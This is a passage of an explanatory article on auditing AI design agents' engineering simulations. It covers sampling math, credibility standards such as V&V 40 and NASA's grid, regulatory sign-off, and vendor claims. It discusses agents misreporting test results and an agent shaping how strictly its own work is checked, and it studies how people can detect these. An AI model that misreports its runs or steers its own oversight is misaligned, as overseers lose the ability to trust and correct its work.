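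| Witnessed tests | Swapped specimens and incorrect mounting | Problems in tests that the witness did not attend | A skilled person's time at every test |
| Held-out conditions | Designs that work only in the expected test | Failures in conditions that nobody tried | Extra tests, and new conditions once the agent has seen the old ones |
| Independent repetition | Most errors in the original test, including accidental ones | Errors in a method that both teams use | More specimens and a second team |

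Protected instruments and logs are mostly a one-time expense and cover every later run, while witnesses and repeat tests must be paid for each time. Logs still take effort to use. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program finished checking only 102 of the 135 papers, mostly because some agents had saved more data than the program or its computer could handle.

The value of independent repetition depends on what the second team does differently. If another laboratory had remade A-Lab's powders and analyzed them with the same software, it would probably have reached the same wrong conclusions, much as an agent's tests can share an error with its code. Reinterpreting the existing data was cheaper and more informative.

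### How many runs to check

An auditor who can't check every run can choose some at random. If an agent has misreported a share p of its runs and the auditor fully checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one misreported run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 5% and n = 45, this is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. The number of checks needed for the same 90% chance rises quickly as misreporting becomes rarer:

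| Share of runs misreported | Runs to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of runs. Forty-five would be enough for the 16,427 simulations in the RoboBuilder trials, though that is fewer than 0.3% of them. If each check meant building and testing a robot, which takes a little under two hours, all 45 would take about 80 hours.

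The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a misreported run. If a check recognises one only half of the time, 45 checks have a 68% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs 91 to restore the 90% chance. The auditor also has to draw the sample from a complete list, because a run missing from the list cannot be chosen. If all 45 reports prove correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent misreported no more than 6.4% of its runs.

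Random checks are a poor way to find one decisive error. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 designs and misreports only the result for the design it recommends. A random sample of 45 runs has a 4.5% chance of including that one. An auditor should therefore check the recommended design and use the random sample to judge the rest of the report.

### A few decisive tests or a full review

One argument is that people do not need to follow an agent's work at all if they repeat a few decisive tests on the finished product. The Volkswagen case supports this, because the engineers in West Virginia revealed the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road, without reading their software. Likewise, anyone can hang 50 kg from a bracket and measure how far it sags, however many simulations the agent ran to design it.

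This works when the test is quick, directly measures the property that matters, and would reveal a large or frequent failure. Two Volkswagens were enough because their emissions were so far above the limit. But showing that a bracket fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 tests, and a few tests cannot show that a magnesium stent will hold up as it dissolves over several months. For such properties, the engineer has to rely on calculations and partial tests, which someone has to review.

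The opposing argument is that a real review is impossible because there is too much material and understanding it takes too much expertise. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program found 14,577 numbers to check in the 99 papers where it found any, or about 147 per paper. At five minutes per number, tracing those in a single paper would take about 12 hours, and the reviewer would still have to judge whether the experiment made sense. A-Lab's 17 days of automated experiments led to more than two years of argument, and its claims had passed peer review at *Nature* before specialists in crystal structure found the errors.

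Sampling partly addresses the objection about volume, since an auditor can estimate how reliable a report is without reading all of it. It does not help an auditor who lacks the expertise to recognise an error. Someone who doesn't know that metals can mix at random in a crystal could do little with a sample of 45 diffraction patterns.

There is little direct evidence of how well people catch errors in agents' technical work. In Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents, sorting out a disputed claim took the user 4.3 more messages on average and the agent 12.7 minutes, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking. These figures cover only cases in which a user had already noticed a problem, so they don't measure how many problems users missed.

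The people who traced numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues had more help than most reviewers, because they saw each passage next to the three best-matching entries from the agent's files. Two of them, working separately, gave the same label to 45 of 48 numbers. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards the number having come from the wrong source, so the first reading had apparently been too generous. Planting defects in an agent's test report and having engineers review it, in an experiment like Smyth and colleagues', would measure how much people miss.

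AI systems can reduce the amount that people have to read. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares a coding agent's report with its records. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to check numbers, and it recognised nearly all the traceable ones but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Claude and the team's matching program were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both accepted, so a reviewer could reasonably start with the numbers they didn't both accept.

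An audit's verdict can depend as much on the AI judge as on the work being judged. GPT-6 Astra, the official judge for *Into the Unknown*, passed 6 of 30 papers on integrity, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the same 30 using the same instructions and criteria. The judges also ran in different software, so the models alone may not explain the difference. Both ranked the papers written by OpenAI's agents as the most reliable, but a company that needs a yes or no on one report would get different answers from the two judges in about a quarter of cases.

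## Who signs off: standards, regulators and company practice

Sign-off is the decision whether a part may be built, sold or used. A person or organisation has to make that decision even when the evidence is incomplete or two AI judges disagree, and must answer for the consequences. Engineers based sign-offs partly on simulations long before AI agents ran any, and professional societies, regulators and testing programmes have written rules for doing so.

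### Evidence in proportion to risk

The main standard for medical devices is ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, and the 2018 edition is still current. According to ASME (2026), the credibility a model needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on it and on what happens if that decision is wrong. A simulation that only picks which of three brackets to test needs less evidence behind it than one that replaces the test. Similarly, a simulation of a bracket for a plant pot needs less evidence than one of a bracket for a lamp above a hospital bed.

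The same model can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies V&V 40 to two uses of a model of the metal plates that hold broken ribs together. One use is to check whether a change to an existing plate, such as a different number of holes, makes it perform worse in a standard bending test. The other is to predict the performance of new shapes, such as pre-curved plates with eight holes. The second use is further from the plates engineers have already measured, and it is the kind of use a design agent usually needs a model for.

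NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) turns the same principle into a grid. One side rates the simulation's influence on the decision, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (controlling, when the simulation is the only evidence). The other rates the harm a wrong decision could do:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
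| 5: Controlling | optional | case by case | full | full | full |
| 4: Significant | optional | case by case | case by case | full | full |
| 3: Moderate | optional | case by case | case by case | case by case | full |
| 2: Minor | optional | optional | optional | case by case | case by case |
| 1: Negligible | optional | optional | optional | optional | case by case |

Simulations in the boxes marked "full" are clear candidates for meeting all 43 of the standard's requirements. For those marked "case by case", managers decide together with NASA's technical authority. The grid is guidance, and projects may adjust it.

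Two of the earlier experiments would get very different ratings on this grid. Nobody has tested the magnesium stent physically, but a second, fuller simulation supports the agent's earlier design. If that simulation counts as credible, the influence is 4. A stent that breaks can kill a patient, so the harm is catastrophic and the full standard would apply. The MIT team had only simulations when it decided which small robots to build, so the influence is 5, but a bad decision wasted less than two hours of work.

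NASA also grades simulations from 0 to 4 on several factors, including validation. For the top validation grade, the results must match measurements of the real system in its operating environment, across its whole range of operation. A match with a higher-fidelity simulation can replace the measurements only if that simulation has earned the same grade, so two unvalidated simulations cannot validate each other. NASA advises against combining grades, so good record-keeping cannot make up for poor validation.

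The two standards differ in who decides how much checking is enough. In a webinar reported by NAFEMS, Linda Knudsen of the engineering firm Syncroness said that NASA's 2008 edition prescribed a level of checking for each level of risk. The V&V 40 committee instead wanted each organisation to determine and communicate its own risk. That suits a field with very different products, but it lets a company with a strong interest in the result choose how much evidence to provide, at least until a regulator reviews the file.

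### A knee implant, step by step

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explains the document's nine steps in slides with the same title. ASME's technical report on the method (2026) uses the example of a tibial tray, the metal plate in an artificial knee that sits on top of the shin bone. Manufacturers make a tray in several sizes and have to show that repeated loading will not crack it. Testing every size is expensive, so engineers simulate all the sizes to find the one with the highest stress and combine this with physical testing, as NAFEMS outlines.

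Steps 1 to 3 define what the model is for. The company first states a question about the real world, such as whether the tray resists fatigue fracture under the loads of the standard test. Pathmanathan warns against questions that are too broad ("Is the device safe?") or that concern the model instead of the device. The rib-plate study has the second problem, since its question for new shapes is whether the model's predictions are accurate. The company then describes the context of use, which here is to rank the sizes so that the worst one goes to the fatigue test. Finally, it assesses the risk. A broken tray means another operation, so the harm is serious. The physical test limits the model's influence, but only for the size chosen using the model.

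In steps 4 to 6, the company plans its evidence before collecting it. It might plan to check the solver against known solutions, run a mesh study and glue strain gauges to real trays. For each kind of evidence, it writes down a scale and picks a target level. In Pathmanathan's example, the scale for the number of test samples runs from a single sample, to several but too few for statistics, to a statistically relevant number. The company then argues that the planned evidence will be sufficient if it turns out as expected. The FDA recommends presenting the plan at this stage, while it is still easy to change.

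Steps 7 to 9 are to carry out the plan, judge whether the results are good enough and write a credibility report separate from the simulation results. The second of these tasks requires judgement because a simulation's error can vary across a single part. *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of Metallic Orthopaedic Total Knee Tibial Components* reports a comparison at one laboratory, where the simulated stress was 6.8% below the measured stress at one point on the tray and 3.1% above it at another.

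Errors this small can still lead a company to test the wrong size. Suppose size A has a real peak stress of 320 MPa at the first point, and size B has 300 MPa at the second. If the same errors apply, the simulation gives 298 MPa for A and 309 MPa for B. The company sends B to the fatigue test, B passes, and nobody tests A, the weaker size. Testing both sizes whenever their simulated stresses are within about 10% of each other would avoid this. The standard practice says that the differences should be considered when choosing the worst size, and that loads in the body will generally differ from those in the test.

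If the company wanted to skip the fatigue test, the question would stay the same, but the model would become almost the only evidence. By the logic of V&V 40, the company would then need much stronger validation, including measurements of what makes trays crack, not just of stress at two points.

### Four regimes compared

The FDA's framework covers several uses of simulation, including simulated device tests, simulated clinical trials on virtual patients, and simulations built into a device's own software. The guidance does not fix how much credibility a submission needs, so FDA reviewers judge each case. Pathmanathan recommends that submissions include validation or other evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour, such as calibration results or arguments that the model is plausible, though both are weaker evidence than validation.

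Aviation rules put more weight on past experience. For large aeroplanes, the American rule 14 CFR 25.307 and its European counterpart, CS 25.307, allow manufacturers to show strength by analysis alone only for structures "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Other structures need physical tests. An unusual lattice bracket designed by an AI agent would have trouble meeting that condition, however well it scored in simulation.

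Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) advisory circular AC 20-146A, an aircraft seat manufacturer can simulate the crash test of a modified seat if the original seat passed a physical one. It can also use simulation to choose the worst configuration for a physical test, as the knee implant's maker did.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, governs the approval of fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers may simulate traffic situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. The approval authority assesses the simulation tools for capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Approval also involves physical tests on tracks and roads. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, applies similar principles to systems that assist a human driver.

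Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that rates new cars, so it cannot keep a car off the market, but a poor rating hurts sales. Its virtual tests began with far-side impacts, in which the crash throws an occupant across the car. The carmaker simulates a range of impacts, and a laboratory physically tests some of them. If the simulations of those impacts do not match the physical results, Euro NCAP does not accept the other simulations.

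| Regime | What a company may simulate | What stays physical | Who runs the tests | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Device tests, virtual patients | Depends on the device; typically bench tests to validate the model | The company or a laboratory it hires | FDA reviewers, from the submitted evidence |
| FAA and EU aviation rules | Structures and seats similar to ones already tested | Tests of new kinds of structure and of the original seat | The manufacturer | The authority, which can inspect and demand tests, or people it authorises |
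| EU automated driving | Rare or dangerous traffic situations | Track and road tests | The manufacturer simulates; the authority or its testing body runs or witnesses physical tests | The approval authority |
| Euro NCAP | Additional crash conditions | Full-scale crashes and tests to validate the model | The carmaker simulates; laboratories crash the cars | Euro NCAP, by comparing the two |

In each regime, engineers check simulations against physical tests, then use them to extend the results to other conditions. This protects well against an error that affects every case, such as a wrong stiffness for the seat frame, because the simulation would also fail to match the physical test. It protects less well against a mistake in a single file. If an agent sets up 20 variants of a seat and enters the wrong occupant mass in the seventeenth, the simulation of the original seat will still match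 its test, so someone has to check the seventeenth file or repeat that run.

### Independence in practice

An accredited laboratory has satisfied an outside body that it can carry out particular tests competently. Accreditation does not show that the customer sent the right specimen. A laboratory can measure a bracket accurately without knowing that the workshop made it from better steel than the production version uses.

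Independent verification and validation goes further, with a separate organisation, ideally with its own managers and budget, examining the work itself. NASA grades this kind of review too. An informal review within the team earns a 1, a formal internal review a 2 and an independent review a 3. For a 4, the reviewers must also assess each factor themselves and reproduce the validation results. NASA's standard does not require any review, but teams must record those that take place and report the findings to decision-makers.

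Regulators can also send someone to witness a test, but they have too few specialists to attend every test or read every analysis. The FAA therefore authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the product well, but the company whose work they check pays their salaries.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how sign-off can fail. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the US House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would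 respond within four seconds. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

The simulator test had correctly shown the danger, but the result did not reach the people who needed it. A more accurate physical model would not have fixed that. The committee also cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported possible undue pressure. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over which employees can be authorised.

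Certification documents would have shown who was responsible for approving each part of the aircraft, but could not show how freely those people felt able to object or how carefully they had checked. Design agents make this harder to judge. If a company's agent writes the analysis and an authorised employee of the same company approves it, the signature in the file doesn't show whether the employee spent three minutes or three days reviewing it.

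### Rules for an agent that runs its own tests

These frameworks generally assume that people set up the simulation, run it and write the report. Only one provision found in NASA and FDA material comes close to covering an agent that does all three, though the aviation and vehicle rules may contain others. It is in a handbook that NASA (2026) published to explain its standard. The handbook notes that AI can be the model, supply its inputs or "automate an M&S activity in the lifecycle" (M&S means models and simulations). In such cases, "assessments need to address possible impacts of AI use on credibility", and practitioners, reviewers and decision makers should know about the risks.

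This would cover an agent that writes a mesh or chooses boundary conditions, but the handbook does not explain how to assess the effect. It also states that NASA's standard may be less applicable to AI that does not itself predict how the real system will respond, such as generative chatbots. These two passages leave it unclear how far the standard applies to a language model that writes a solver's input file. The model does not predict how the part will respond, but one wrong number in the file can completely change the solver's prediction. The handbook only gives guidance, and NASA says that even the standard is mandatory only when a programme's own directive cites it.

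The FDA's guidance covers models based on physical principles and excludes standalone machine-learning models. In a hybrid model, according to Pathmanathan, only the physics-based components are in scope. If an agent optimises a stent using a surrogate trained on a finite element model, the guidance covers the finite element model but not the surrogate. This gap matters less if the company simulates the final design again with the finite element model, which it should do anyway.

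Parts of the existing rules would still help with agents. NASA describes a simple check in which the program copies every input to a log, so that someone can compare the log with what the analyst intended and catch errors such as a wrongly entered load. NASA also defines a peer review as one by *persons* of equal technical standing to those responsible for the work. Taken literally, that definition excludes review by a second AI agent, which is sensible given how often two models fail on the same problem.

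A less obvious weakness of V&V 40 is that the applicant chooses the scale and target for each kind of evidence. An agent that drafts the credibility plan would therefore help decide how strictly others check its own simulation. It could argue persuasively that two strain gauges are enough. A person could prevent this by setting the targets before the agent starts work. Showing the plan to the FDA at step 6 would also prevent it, if the reviewers look closely.

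### What companies say they do

Vendors of engineering software describe very different amounts of human involvement. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, announced agents for goals that can take hundreds or thousands of reasoning steps, and plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026. One of them generates, checks and repairs simulation meshes. Another finds a bug in a chip design, rewrites the design to prove that the fix works and produces a record of the repair. A single system therefore does the work, tests it and reports on it.

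Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys says in Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that "the crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven". Synopsys also says that teams can "reduce intervention" as they gain confidence, so the customer decides how many checkpoints remain. That confidence can grow simply because nobody has noticed an error. Tom's Hardware adds that no vendor has yet described when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer.

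Flexcompute (2026), which sells physics simulation software, advertises less human involvement. According to its press release, agents design photonic chips, which carry light instead of electric current. The agents propose a layout, simulate it, check that a factory could make it and revise it "without human input between steps". The company says the results are as good as an expert's and ready to send to a factory within hours. The release gives no measurements from a manufactured chip and does not mention who approves a layout for production.

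The two companies' statements can both be true, since a person can be uninvolved for hours and still approve the final layout. But that person would see one finished design and perhaps a summary of hundreds of simulations. Both companies also have a commercial interest in their claims, and neither describes how a customer checked a particular design.

MathWorks, which makes the modelling program Simulink, gives a more detailed example in *The hidden friction in AI-assisted Engineering*. Rouleau and Ghidella asked an agent to model how a car's disc brakes heat up. The agent first wrote a plan with its assumptions, equations, parameters and tests. It built the model only after engineers had reviewed the plan, then wrote and ran the tests. Rouleau and Ghidella say engineers still review the work and remain responsible for the result.

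Reviewing the plan first is a good idea, because a wrong assumption is easier to spot in a list than in a finished model. But the agent derived each test from the assumptions and expected behaviour in that plan, so the tests would share any error the reviewers missed, such as a wrong figure for the heat the brake disc absorbs. Rouleau and Ghidella acknowledge that it remains to be shown whether a real system would behave as the engineers intended.

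Evidence from engineers outside these companies is thin. *The Intelligent Workflow* (Grosser, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with researchers, practising engineers, founders and executives, conducted for the MIT Mobility Initiative. Grosser describes engineers becoming supervisors who set constraints and choose among designs, and warns of a "verification gap" when agents produce plausible designs faster than anyone can check them. He argues that certification will come to depend on reproducible records, with fixed model versions, saved prompts and standard tests.

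Such records would make an audit much easier, but a reproducible result can still be wrong. The bracket model with the rigid wall, for example, gives the same wrong tip drop on every run. Grosser also claims that AI has "collapsed the need for physical validation" in the car industry, which is hard to reconcile with the physical tests that the EU and Euro NCAP still use.

Grosser's interviews were exploratory and produced no percentages, so they don't show how many engineers check an agent's set-up before approving a design, or how long they spend on it. There seems to be a lack of surveys that measure this. Even a good survey would rely on engineers' own accounts, and people tend to overstate how carefully they check. A company could get better evidence by planting errors in simulations awaiting approval to see whether its engineers catch them.
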